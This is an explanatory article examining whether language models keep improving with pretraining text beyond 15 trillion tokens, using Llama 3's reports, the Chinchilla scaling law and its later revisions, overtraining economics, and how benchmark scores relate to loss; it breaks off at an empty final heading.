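# Can language models keep gaining from more pretraining text after 15 trillion tokens?

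## What Llama 3 reported about training on 15 trillion tokens

A large language model is a computer program that developers build in two stages. In pretraining, the program learns from a very large body of text to predict each piece of text, called a token, from the ones before it. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. For several years, developers improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Whether more text would keep helping became a more pressing question in April 2024, when Meta released two models that had each been trained on about 15 trillion tokens and were, by Meta's account, still improving.

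A token is the unit of text that a model processes. It averages about 0.8 of an English word, so 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size is the number it has, so an "8B" model has eight billion. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave one tenth, the loss is 2.30. A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 academic subjects.

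Training also takes computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, needs roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. A developer with a fixed amount of computation must therefore trade model size against the number of training tokens. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion for one of 10 billion. Developers call that split compute-optimal, or "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model the team used to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained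 on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, which used the same amount of computation but had four times the parameters and was trained on about a fifth as many tokens.

An overtrained model is one trained on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. Developers usually do this deliberately, because the compute-optimal split between model size and tokens minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model for every answer, which is lower for a small model. Training an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 2022 estimates, 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP would have been enough to train a compute-optimal model with 67 billion parameters.

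### The claim and its wording

Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta wrote that the compute-optimal amount of text for an 8B model is about 200 billion tokens, but that performance kept improving "even after the model is trained on two orders of magnitude more data". It also reported that both models "continued to improve log-linearly after we trained them on up to 15T tokens". Meta added that larger models can reach the same performance with less training compute, but that people generally prefer the smaller ones because they take less compute to run.

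The arithmetic is slightly looser than the prose. Fifteen trillion is 75 times 200 billion, so "two orders of magnitude" rounds up. (Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio would put the optimum for 8 billion parameters nearer 160 billion tokens, and against that figure 15 trillion is a little over 90 times.)

"Log-linearly" carries most of the weight. On the natural reading, a score S rises with the logarithm of the tokens D:

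S = a + b × log D

Each time D grows by the same factor, S goes up by the same number of points. Going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would then add as much as going from 200 to 400 billion did. The gains do not stop, but each equal gain takes twice as much additional text as the one before. Going from 200 billion to 15 trillion tokens took a little over six doublings, and the same number of doublings again would reach about 1,100 trillion tokens.

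Meta did not define "performance". The passage follows a paragraph about scaling laws for benchmark scores, which favors the reading above. But researchers also use "log-linear" for a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, and a loss that falls along such a line flattens out in ordinary units. The word "after" is also imprecise. Meta's runs ended at about 15 trillion tokens, so its engineers could only have seen that the log-linear trend held up to that point.

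Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a less technical account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview released the same day. He said the company had expected the 70B model to "asymptote more", but "even by the end it was still learning", and more tokens would have made it "somewhat better". Meta stopped because it had other uses for the chips, chiefly work on Llama 4. Meta's model card puts the 70B run at 6.4 million GPU hours, so doubling the tokens would have taken about 6.4 million more.

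### What Meta did not publish

The announcement does not plot performance against tokens for either model, and it does not give the benchmarks behind the claim or the slope of the line. The model card lists only final scores. Three months later, Meta's Llama Team published a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its pretraining chapter plots the loss of small models trained with at most 10²² FLOP and a forecast of one benchmark score from training compute. The 8B run used about 70 times as much compute as the largest of those experiments. The forecasts are also for compute-optimal models, so they do not show what happens to a model trained on 75 times its optimal number of tokens.

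The final scores don't show how much the model gained from each additional token. On MMLU, the base 8B model scored 66.6 and its predecessor, Llama 2 7B, scored 45.7. The newer model was trained on about eight times as many tokens, or three doublings, so the gain averages seven points per doubling. More tokens can't be credited with all of it, because Meta also changed the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), the filters and the mix of sources. The Llama Team credits its gains mainly to better and more diverse data together with larger scale. Llama 2 70B is a more informative comparison because its training used about as much compute as that of Llama 3 8B. It scored 69.7 on MMLU, so with similar compute Meta produced a model that was three points weaker but almost nine times smaller. The published figures don't separate the effect of training on more tokens from the effect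 of better text.

Meta did not specify whether the points on its line came from several copies of a model trained for different lengths or from one model saved at intervals during a single run. The two methods give different results because the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment a model makes at each step, normally shrinks toward the end of a run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model stopped partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that token count. Midway points from a single run therefore look worse than they should, and the later gains look bigger.

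The mix of training text may also have changed as the models improved. While pretraining its largest model, the Llama Team raised the shares of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages late in the run and cut back subsets it had come to think were poor. It trained the 8B and 70B models with similar recipes. The text used at the end of training can change a model's scores considerably. In one experiment, the team added the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks to the final part of an 8B run, and scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other. This is no reason to doubt that Meta's engineers saw the gains they reported, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the number of tokens.

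### The 15 trillion tokens

Meta collected the corpus from publicly available sources and used no data from its own users. The April announcement put it at over 15 trillion tokens, seven times the size of Llama 2's and with four times as much code. More than 5% was non-English text, in over 30 languages. The Llama Team's paper gives Llama 2's corpus as 1.8 trillion tokens, which makes the new one a little more than eight times as large. The new tokenizer also averages more characters per token, 3.94 on a sample of English against 3.17 before, so the Llama 3 models trained on about ten times as much text as their predecessors.

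The Llama Team reported a final mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 7.5 trillion tokens of general text and 2.5 trillion of code. Much of the corpus came from the web. The team removed duplicate URLs, documents and lines, dropped adult sites and sites with a lot of personal information, and filtered the rest for quality with classifiers, some of them trained on labels produced by Llama 2. It also sampled some subjects, such as arts and entertainment, less often than they occur on the web. The data extends to the end of 2023.

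Meta released the models but not the corpus. In a review published the same day, Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), Nathan Lambert remarked that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its data. He also noticed in the model card that the 8B model's training text ends in March 2023 and the 70B model's in December 2023. He suspected the earlier date was a typo until he had it confirmed. Meta's claim about "both" models therefore covers two runs on overlapping but different corpora. That arguably strengthens the claim a little, since the pattern appeared twice, but it means the pair is not a controlled experiment in model size.

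### Karpathy's reading

The most quoted reaction came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. He wrote on X that the Chinchilla rule gives the most compute-efficient way to reach a given loss, not the point at which a model stops improving. He thought Meta's result suggested that most models then in use were very far from that point, and The Decoder used his estimate in its headline, *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*. He hoped other companies would follow by training small models for longer.

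Karpathy was responding to the announcement on the day it appeared, and it included no curve to extrapolate. He also did not say what amount of text his factor of 100 to 1,000 should multiply. If it applies to the 200 billion tokens that are optimal for an 8B model, it means 20 to 200 trillion, and Llama 3 had already trained on most of the lower figure. If it applies to the 15 trillion tokens Llama 3 was trained on, it means 1,500 to 15,000 trillion. By "undertrained", he meant that a model had not converged, or reached the point where more training text no longer helps. The 8B model was undertrained in that sense, even though it had trained on more than the compute-optimal amount of text. Lambert concluded that developers who do not train on all the text they have will fall behind those who do.

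### Three questions in one sentence

Meta reported that models of two fixed sizes kept improving as they trained on more text, up to 15 trillion tokens. This answers only one of the three parts of the question "does more data help?", which is whether a model of fixed size gains from training on more text.

Whether a larger model gains from more tokens is a separate question, because the compute-optimal number of tokens grows with model size. Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly the same number as the 8B and 70B models, and Meta regarded it as close to compute-optimal. The Llama Team had fitted its own version of the Chinchilla rule, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the 2022 ratio. In this fit, the optimal number of tokens grows as compute to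 the power 0.53. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.47. Tokens therefore grow as parameters to the power 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. For 8 billion parameters, the rule gives about 200 billion tokens. Meta's April announcement gave the same figure under the Chinchilla name, but Meta may well have taken it from its own fit.

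The table sets the three models against both rules. The multiples are arithmetic from the published figures.

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the optimum, Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio | Multiple of the optimum, Llama Team's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 15T | about 1,900 | about 90 | about 75 |
| 70B | 15T | about 210 | about 10 | 6 to 7 |
| 405B | 15.6T | about 39 | just under 2 | just under 1 |

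Fifteen trillion tokens was far more than the compute-optimal amount for the 8B model but about right for the 405B model. More text is optional for a small model, since Meta could have stopped the 8B run at a few trillion tokens and still had a usable product. Models larger than 405B need more text to make the best use of compute, because the optimal number of tokens rises with the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' table gives 21.2 trillion tokens as the optimum for 1 trillion parameters, and the Llama Team's fit, extended to the same size, gives about 46 trillion. Both numbers extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind them, and the Llama Team found that missing the optimum slightly matters less as training compute grows. Still, both rules imply that larger dense models need more text.

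It remains unclear whether the extra tokens must be new. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one full pass over the corpus and left repetition to later work, so D in their rule counts tokens that the model is trained on for the first time. Meta never stated how many of its 15 trillion tokens were distinct. The corpus contained about as many tokens as the training runs used, which suggests roughly a single pass, but the team gave some sources extra weight and may have done so by repeating them. Zuckerberg told Patel that the 70B model would have kept improving if Meta had fed it more data "or rotated the high value tokens through again". He treated new and repeated text as interchangeable there, but cited no experiment to support this.

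## How loss falls as a model of fixed size reads more text

Meta published no curve of loss against tokens for its 8B and 70B models. The best substitute is an equation from the Chinchilla paper that predicts a model's loss from its size and the number of tokens it trains on. It gives an estimate of how much an 8B model's loss fell between 200 billion and 15 trillion tokens, and how much further it could fall with more text.

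### The Chinchilla law

Researchers call an equation of this kind a scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential one for language models. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of that advice to Kaplan's team using one learning-rate schedule for all its runs, which made models trained on little text look worse than they were.

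Hoffmann's team matched each schedule to the length of its run. It then estimated the best split of compute in three ways: by training models of fixed sizes for different lengths, by training models of many sizes with equal compute, and by fitting one equation to the final losses of all these runs. The equation is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants fitted to the measured losses.

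E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "She was born in" can continue in many ways, and training can't reveal which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, since a model with N parameters can only approximate the perfect predictor, however well it is trained. B/D^β is the extra loss due to stopping after D tokens. This data term is the only one that shrinks when a model of fixed size trains on more text. Later formulas that allow for repeated tokens start from this equation.

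Mathematical results on simpler cases suggested that α and β might each be about one half. The fit gave lower values, so both terms shrink more slowly than that:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

### Why the gains shrink

Each doubling of D multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, which cuts it by about 18%. The gain from each doubling is therefore about 0.82 times the gain from the one before. After six doublings, the gain per doubling is about 31% of its starting value.

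Loss cannot stay exactly log-linear, because if every doubling of the text lowered it by the same amount, it would eventually fall below E and then below zero. A power law can still look log-linear over a short stretch. For an 8B model, the equation gives gains of 0.022 and 0.018 from the last two doublings before 15 trillion tokens, which an engineer could easily mistake for equal steps on a noisy plot. A benchmark score can also rise in a straight line while the loss flattens, so Meta's claim and the power law may both be right.

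The gains also add up to a finite total, which is the whole remaining data term. They form a geometric series, so all future gains together equal the next gain divided by 0.18, or about 5.6 times that gain.

### The law applied to an 8B model

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the size term stays at about 0.175 however long the model trains. At 200 billion tokens, the data term is about 0.28 and the total loss is 2.15. At 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.084 and the total loss is 1.95. The extra 14.8 trillion tokens removed about 70% of the loss that more text could still remove at 200 billion tokens.

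Doubling the training text from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.015. Doubling it from 200 to 400 billion lowered the loss by 0.050, more than three times as much. If loss followed a log-linear trend, the two gains would be equal. Unlimited new text could lower the loss by only 0.084 from its level at 15 trillion tokens. Because loss is a logarithm, a fall of 0.015 means that the model gives the correct next token about 1.5% more probability on geometric average, and a fall of 0.084 means about 9% more.

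Increasing the model's size has a larger effect. At 15 trillion tokens, a 70B model has a size term of 0.083, compared with 0.175 for the 8B model, so its loss is about 0.09 lower. That loss is slightly below the 1.865 that the 8B model would approach with unlimited text. Training the 70B model takes almost nine times as much compute.

These figures illustrate the shape of the curve and are not measurements of Llama 3. Hoffmann's team fitted the constants using its own text, tokenizer and model design, and Llama 3 differs in all three.

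### Revisions to the law

The published constants turned out to have two problems. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit at the research institute Epoch AI. They did not have the original data, so they took 240 runs from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper and turned the color of each point back into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. Their own fit to these points was

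L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

One problem was that the paper rounded the exponent on tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was a mistake in the fitting procedure, which the original team confirmed. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. The paper contained two signs of this mistake. Its margins of error were so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it would take about 600,000 training runs to justify them, and its equation implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods gave about 20. The corrected equation also gives about 20, so the well-known ratio still holds. But the correction lowers the data term at 15 trillion tokens from 0.084 to 0.032, which reduces the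 estimate of what an 8B model can still gain from more text.

Later work questioned the form of the equation as well as its constants. Because the Chinchilla law adds a size term to a data term, it implies that doubling the text lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by exactly the same amount. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that it fails. Increasing size and text together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains would predict, so larger models gained more from the same extra text. The team proposed one additional constant, k:

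L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, the new equation is the Chinchilla law. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new equation reduced the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The improvement was largest for models trained on very little or very much text for their size, and Llama 3 8B is in the second group. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, the fitted k was much closer to 1, and the new equation did no better than the Chinchilla law.

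Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found the same interaction at a much smaller scale. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, tuning each run to get as much as possible from its text. Larger models gained more from additional text, whereas the additive law predicts the same gain at every model size.

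Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added text quality to the equation by replacing the data term with B/(D^β × Q^γ), where Q is 1 for clean, representative text and falls toward 0 as the text gets worse. In the simplest version, a corpus with 10% corrupted tokens has a Q of 0.9. Their results come from small models and deliberately added noise, so they are weak evidence about real web pages. In this equation, better text shrinks only the data term, so it cannot lower the loss below the limit set by the model's size.

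The table applies four sets of constants to the 8B example. The numbers are arithmetic from the published constants. Those in the last row are rough, because the paper gives its exponents to only two decimal places. (Videau and colleagues also fitted a second set of runs, but its losses appear to be in a different unit.)

| Constants | Fall in loss from 15T to 30T tokens | Fall in loss from unlimited new text after 15T | Fall in loss from 8B to 70B parameters at 15T |
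|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.015 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.093 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.092 |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | about 0.008 | about 0.02 | about 0.2 |

In every row, moving to 70B parameters lowers the loss by more than any amount of further text would. Every revision also suggests a smaller remaining gain from text than the 2022 constants do.

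### How far to trust the extrapolation

An 8B model is within the range of sizes behind the Chinchilla law, but 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the longest run.

The answers in the table differ because a loss that is flattening out could be close to a high floor or falling slowly toward a lower one, and the two look almost the same over the range of the experiments. For an 8B model at 500 billion tokens, the published constants give a total loss of 2.08 and the revised ones give 2.10. But more text could still remove 0.22 of that loss under the published constants, compared with 0.11 under the revised ones. Videau and colleagues had the same difficulty fitting their own runs, none of which was long enough for the loss to level off. They warned against reading their very low estimates of E as evidence that the floor had disappeared.

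In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the additive equation in the standard way to four published sets of runs, including those behind the Chinchilla and Llama 3 scaling laws. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach the same loss. More careful fitting does not necessarily remove the problem. In a test on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of about 75. These comparisons all assume 20 tokens per parameter, so they do not directly measure the uncertainty for a model with 1,900.

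Tests on overtrained models stop far short of that ratio. Videau and colleagues tested the additive law on runs with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter and found that its predictions were off by 1.9% on average. For an 8B model with a loss of 1.95, that is an error of about 0.04, more than twice the gain that the published constants predict from the next doubling. The law therefore reliably predicts the direction of the curve and its general flattening, but it is not precise enough to show whether going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.007 or 0.015.

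### Why developers overtrain small models

Developers often train small models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. The survey *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls models trained this way "inference-optimal", where inference means running a finished model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a 2023 paper by Sardana and Frankle, addresses the tradeoff between training cost and running cost. Besiroglu and colleagues cite this tradeoff as one of the questions that depend on the law's constants.

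With the published constants, the law gives a rough estimate of the least training compute needed to reach the 8B model's loss of 1.95. A model of about 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what the 8B run used. But the larger model takes more compute to run. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to make a prediction. Training takes 6, because the program also works backward through the model to correct it, and that step takes twice as much compute as the prediction. In use, the 8B model therefore needs about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token than the larger model, which makes up for its extra training compute after about 10 trillion tokens.

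The revised constants hardly change the break-even point. Under them, a 34B model trained on only 640 billion tokens matches the 8B model with less than a fifth of its training compute, but the 34B model also takes more compute to run. The 8B model therefore makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 11 trillion tokens in use, which is less text than it was trained on. Overtraining makes sense for a model with very many users, but not for one that a company uses only occasionally.

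*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that its overtrained small models perform better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. Small models also need less memory, so they fit on cheaper hardware. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists hardware limits and ease of deployment among the reasons developers depart from the compute-optimal rule. It adds that compute budgets are often flexible, so a team that can't easily fit a larger model on its machines can train a small one for longer.

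### Does "still improving" mean "keep going"?

Meta reports that its models were still improving at 15 trillion tokens, which suggests that more text would have improved them further. Developers should train on more text only if the improvement is worth its cost and the same compute would not bring a larger improvement if used differently.

The models were still improving, but this gives little support to either premise. Under a power law, loss keeps falling at every finite number of tokens, whether a model has a lot left to gain or almost nothing. The relevant measure is the size of the next gain compared with the alternatives.

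Doubling the training text of an 8B model from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens doubles the training compute, to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and lowers the loss by 0.015 under the published constants or 0.007 under the revised ones. Doubling the parameters instead, with the same 15 trillion tokens, uses the same compute and lowers the loss by 0.037 under either set of constants. Using the extra compute for a larger model therefore reduces the loss two and a half to five times as much, and it requires no new text.

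This objection is strong for a developer who wants the lowest possible loss, but much weaker for one who needs an 8B model, because a 16B model costs twice as much to run. That developer can only choose between more text, better text and stopping. Whether more text is worth it depends on how many people will use the model and what else the chips could be doing. Zuckerberg gave other uses for the chips as the reason for ending the 70B run.

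The objection also weakens as models grow. At 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, with the published constants, doubling the text lowers the predicted loss by 0.015 and doubling the model's size lowers it by 0.010. With the revised constants, the reductions are 0.007 and 0.009. Given the uncertainty in the fits, doubling the text and doubling the size are about equally good uses of compute, as expected for a model near the compute-optimal point.

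### How Meta chose the size of its largest model

Meta did not rely on the 2022 constants to find that point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a fit on Meta's own text. The Llama Team picked a series of compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each one, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters in all. At each budget, it drew a parabola through the losses and took the lowest point as the compute-optimal model. It then fitted a power law to the number of tokens those models had trained on:

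D* = 0.29 × C^0.53

D* is the optimal number of tokens and C is the training compute in FLOP. This fit gave the optimum of 16.55 trillion tokens that the team reported for its planned run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The printed formula, with 0.29 and 0.53, gives about 10.5 trillion tokens instead. Rounding explains part of the difference, because a small change in the exponent has a large effect when C is a 26-digit number. But even the largest constants that round to 0.29 and 0.53 give only about 14.3 trillion, so the original calculation must have differed in some other way that the paper does not describe. Anyone using the fit should start from the reported optimum and the exponent, and leave out the constant 0.29.

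The planned run also used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest experiment behind the fit. The parabolas became flatter as the compute budgets grew, which gave Meta some protection against extrapolation error. That protection covers only modest departures from the optimum, not one as large as the 8B model's.

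## Why benchmark scores rise in a straight line, and when the line bends

Developers and users compare models by benchmark scores far more often than by loss. If Meta's scores rose in a straight line while the loss flattened as the Chinchilla law predicts, then later reductions in loss must have raised scores more than earlier reductions of the same size.

### What counts as a log-linear gain

A log-linear score rises by the same number of points each time the training text doubles. One can test this by training copies of one model on 1, 2, 4 and 8 trillion tokens and comparing the three gains. If the gains shrink, the line bends. The test needs at least three scores, because a straight line passes through any two points.

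When loss follows a power law, its curve bends from the start, because each doubling of pretraining text lowers loss by less than the one before. An S-curve, or sigmoid, describes a quantity with a floor and a ceiling. It rises slowly near the floor, fastest halfway up, and slowly again near the ceiling. Accuracy has both limits, since guessing earns some points and no model can score above 100%.

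Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training tokens only over part of its range. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, MMLU accuracy rose by an average of seven points per doubling of training tokens. At that rate, Llama 3 8B would pass 100% in fewer than five more doublings, at about 410 trillion tokens.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) cites work by Finnveden and by Owen that extrapolated scores with straight lines and sigmoids. Loss can follow a power law while scores follow a logarithmic law. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers varied the amount of pretraining text and tested the models on translation. They fitted a power law to the loss on the task and a logarithmic law to the scores, and the logarithmic law predicted the scores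 well when the pretraining text resembled the task.

### Llama 3's two-step forecast

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* forecasts benchmark scores with an S-curve, but its first step is to fit a straight line. The line relates training compute to the normalized negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, which is the loss on those answers alone, using results from small compute-optimal models. Compute has to be on a logarithmic scale, because a falling line fitted to raw FLOP counts up to 10²² would be far below zero at 3.8 × 10²⁵, and this loss can't be negative. Likelihood is easier to fit than accuracy because it changes gradually. If the probability of a correct answer rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong option still has 40%, the likelihood improves but the accuracy score stays the same.

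In the second step, the team fitted a sigmoid that converts the likelihood into accuracy, adding data from the older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small experiments. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the combined forecast only slightly underestimated the 405B model's score, despite extrapolating over what the team calls four orders of magnitude of compute.

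This success does not support the claim about the 8B model, because the first step is fitted to compute-optimal models, which get larger as their training text grows. The second step might still apply to the 8B model, if models with the same likelihood have the same accuracy regardless of how they reached it. A forecast for the 8B model would then need a new first step fitted to models of one size, but Meta did not publish one.

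In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found two-step forecasts less reliable than formulas that predict accuracy directly from compute. They fitted each method to smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their direct formula missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attributed the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies.

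Forecasts are also less reliable when they extrapolate too far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used public checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) to predict the pass rates of the 12B Pythia model. The predictions became reliable only when the largest checkpoint in the fit was within about 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Meta's forecast went about 3.6 orders of magnitude beyond its largest experiment, so its accuracy on one benchmark may have been partly luck.

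### The straight part of an S-curve

Let p be accuracy on a benchmark where guessing earns nothing, and suppose p follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of the tokens:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + s × log₂ D))

The constant c shifts the curve sideways and s sets its steepness. The gain per doubling is approximately s × p × (1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a doubling that adds 5 points at 50% adds about 3 at 80% and less than 1 at 95%.

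The middle of the curve is nearly straight. With these numbers, the score takes about eight and a half doublings to rise from 30% to 70%, and it stays within half a point of a straight line throughout, a difference too small to detect in any ordinary set of training runs. Going from 95% to 99% takes about as many doublings.

Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test such as MMLU, so a sigmoid that rises from there to 100% is steepest at 62.5%. If MMLU scores follow such a curve, Llama 3 8B was near the straightest part when Meta stopped training it, with a score of 66.6%. The curve would have produced a straight line up to 15 trillion tokens.

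The table compares three curves that match at 1.5 and 15 trillion tokens. The scores are invented, and, as before, guessing earns no points. The power law here applies to the error rate, which falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in text.

| Curve | 1.5T | 4.7T | 15T | 150T | 1,500T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| S-curve | 50.0 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
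| Power law in error | 50.0 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 75.5 | 82.9 |

Within the first tenfold range, the curves differ by less than a point. They are up to 4.5 points apart after the next tenfold increase, and up to 12 after another. The predicted gains from doubling the text from 15 to 30 trillion tokens are 4.5, 4.1 and 3.6 points, so the choice of curve hardly matters to a developer deciding on that step. It matters a great deal for estimating how far the gains can go.

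The S-curve can also make a score look straighter than the loss behind it. Under the published Chinchilla constants, the fall in loss shrinks by about 18% with each doubling of the data. To keep the score rising by the same number of points, each unit of loss reduction would have to add about 22% more accuracy than it did one doubling earlier. That can happen only on the lower half of the S-curve, where the slope is increasing. On the upper half, the loss and the S-curve both flatten, so the score bends sooner than either would suggest alone.

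Over the six doublings from 200 billion to 15 trillion tokens, the slope would have to more than triple. A sigmoid's slope can grow that much only if the score starts at about 8% above guessing or lower and doesn't pass the halfway point by the end. So if benchmark loss follows the Chinchilla law, Meta's line was probably bending slightly on most tests, though noise could easily hide the bend.

### Scores of overtrained models

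Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested the link between loss and scores on overtrained models shortly before Llama 3 appeared. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They found that the average error rate over 17 tests falls exponentially as loss falls:

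Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants. When fitted to runs that used far less compute, the formula predicted the average error of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 3.6% of its actual value.

Single benchmarks were much harder to predict than the average. For a compute-optimal 6.9B model trained on one of the three collections, the forecast of average error was off by only 0.05%, but the forecast for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was off by 26%. On the other two collections, the HellaSwag forecasts were off by about 80%. The forecast of the average was also sensitive to which models were included in the fit, and leaving out one 1.4B model raised its error from 0.05% to more than 10%. Average performance could therefore be log-linear even if performance on most of the individual tests is not.

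For a model of fixed size, the equation also implies a minimum error rate, because the loss cannot fall below a floor set by the model's size.

Krajewski and colleagues reached the same implication without using loss. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, on up to 350 billion tokens. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy, −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. This curve is S-shaped, which the data required, because on two of the tests accuracy first sped up and later slowed down. For other ratios of text to size, they used

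−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This formula copies the form of the Chinchilla law but drops the constant for unpredictable text, on the assumption that a perfect model could answer every question. Its predictions were off by 1.8 points on average for runs left out of the fit. Under it, a model with N parameters can't exceed an accuracy of e^(−A/N^α) however much text it trains on, whereas a straight line has no ceiling. But the experiments stopped at 160 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of Llama 3 8B's ratio, so they don't show where the ceiling is for that model.

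*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tests high ratios of tokens to parameters more directly. It includes 1.3-billion-parameter models trained at Meta on either 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, or about 770 and 1,540 tokens per parameter, close to the range of Llama 3 8B. Doubling the text left the average score on 13 standard benchmarks at 57.7 and raised MMLU from 44.5 to 45.5. In a variant with extra connections between neighboring tokens, the average went from 58.9 to 58.7 and MMLU from 47.0 to 46.8.

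This small model had stopped gaining on benchmarks, but it was still getting better at predicting text. Its perplexity (e raised to the loss) on Wikipedia text fell from 13.67 to 13.30, which means the loss fell by about 0.027.

Model size had a much larger effect in the same experiments. At 1 trillion tokens, a 3B model scored 53.2 on MMLU and an 8B model scored 60.6. The 8B model's score was also still rising quickly with more text. Allen-Zhu estimated from full training curves that the extra connections saved about 30% of the tokens needed to reach a given MMLU score, and they added 1.8 points at the end of training. Together, those figures imply that the score was rising by roughly 3.5 points per doubling of text at about 125 tokens per parameter, compared with 1 point or less for the 1.3B model. The comparison is rough because each configuration had only two runs, at different learning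 rates, but it is consistent with gains slowing as the amount of text grows relative to the model's size.

### Scores within one training run

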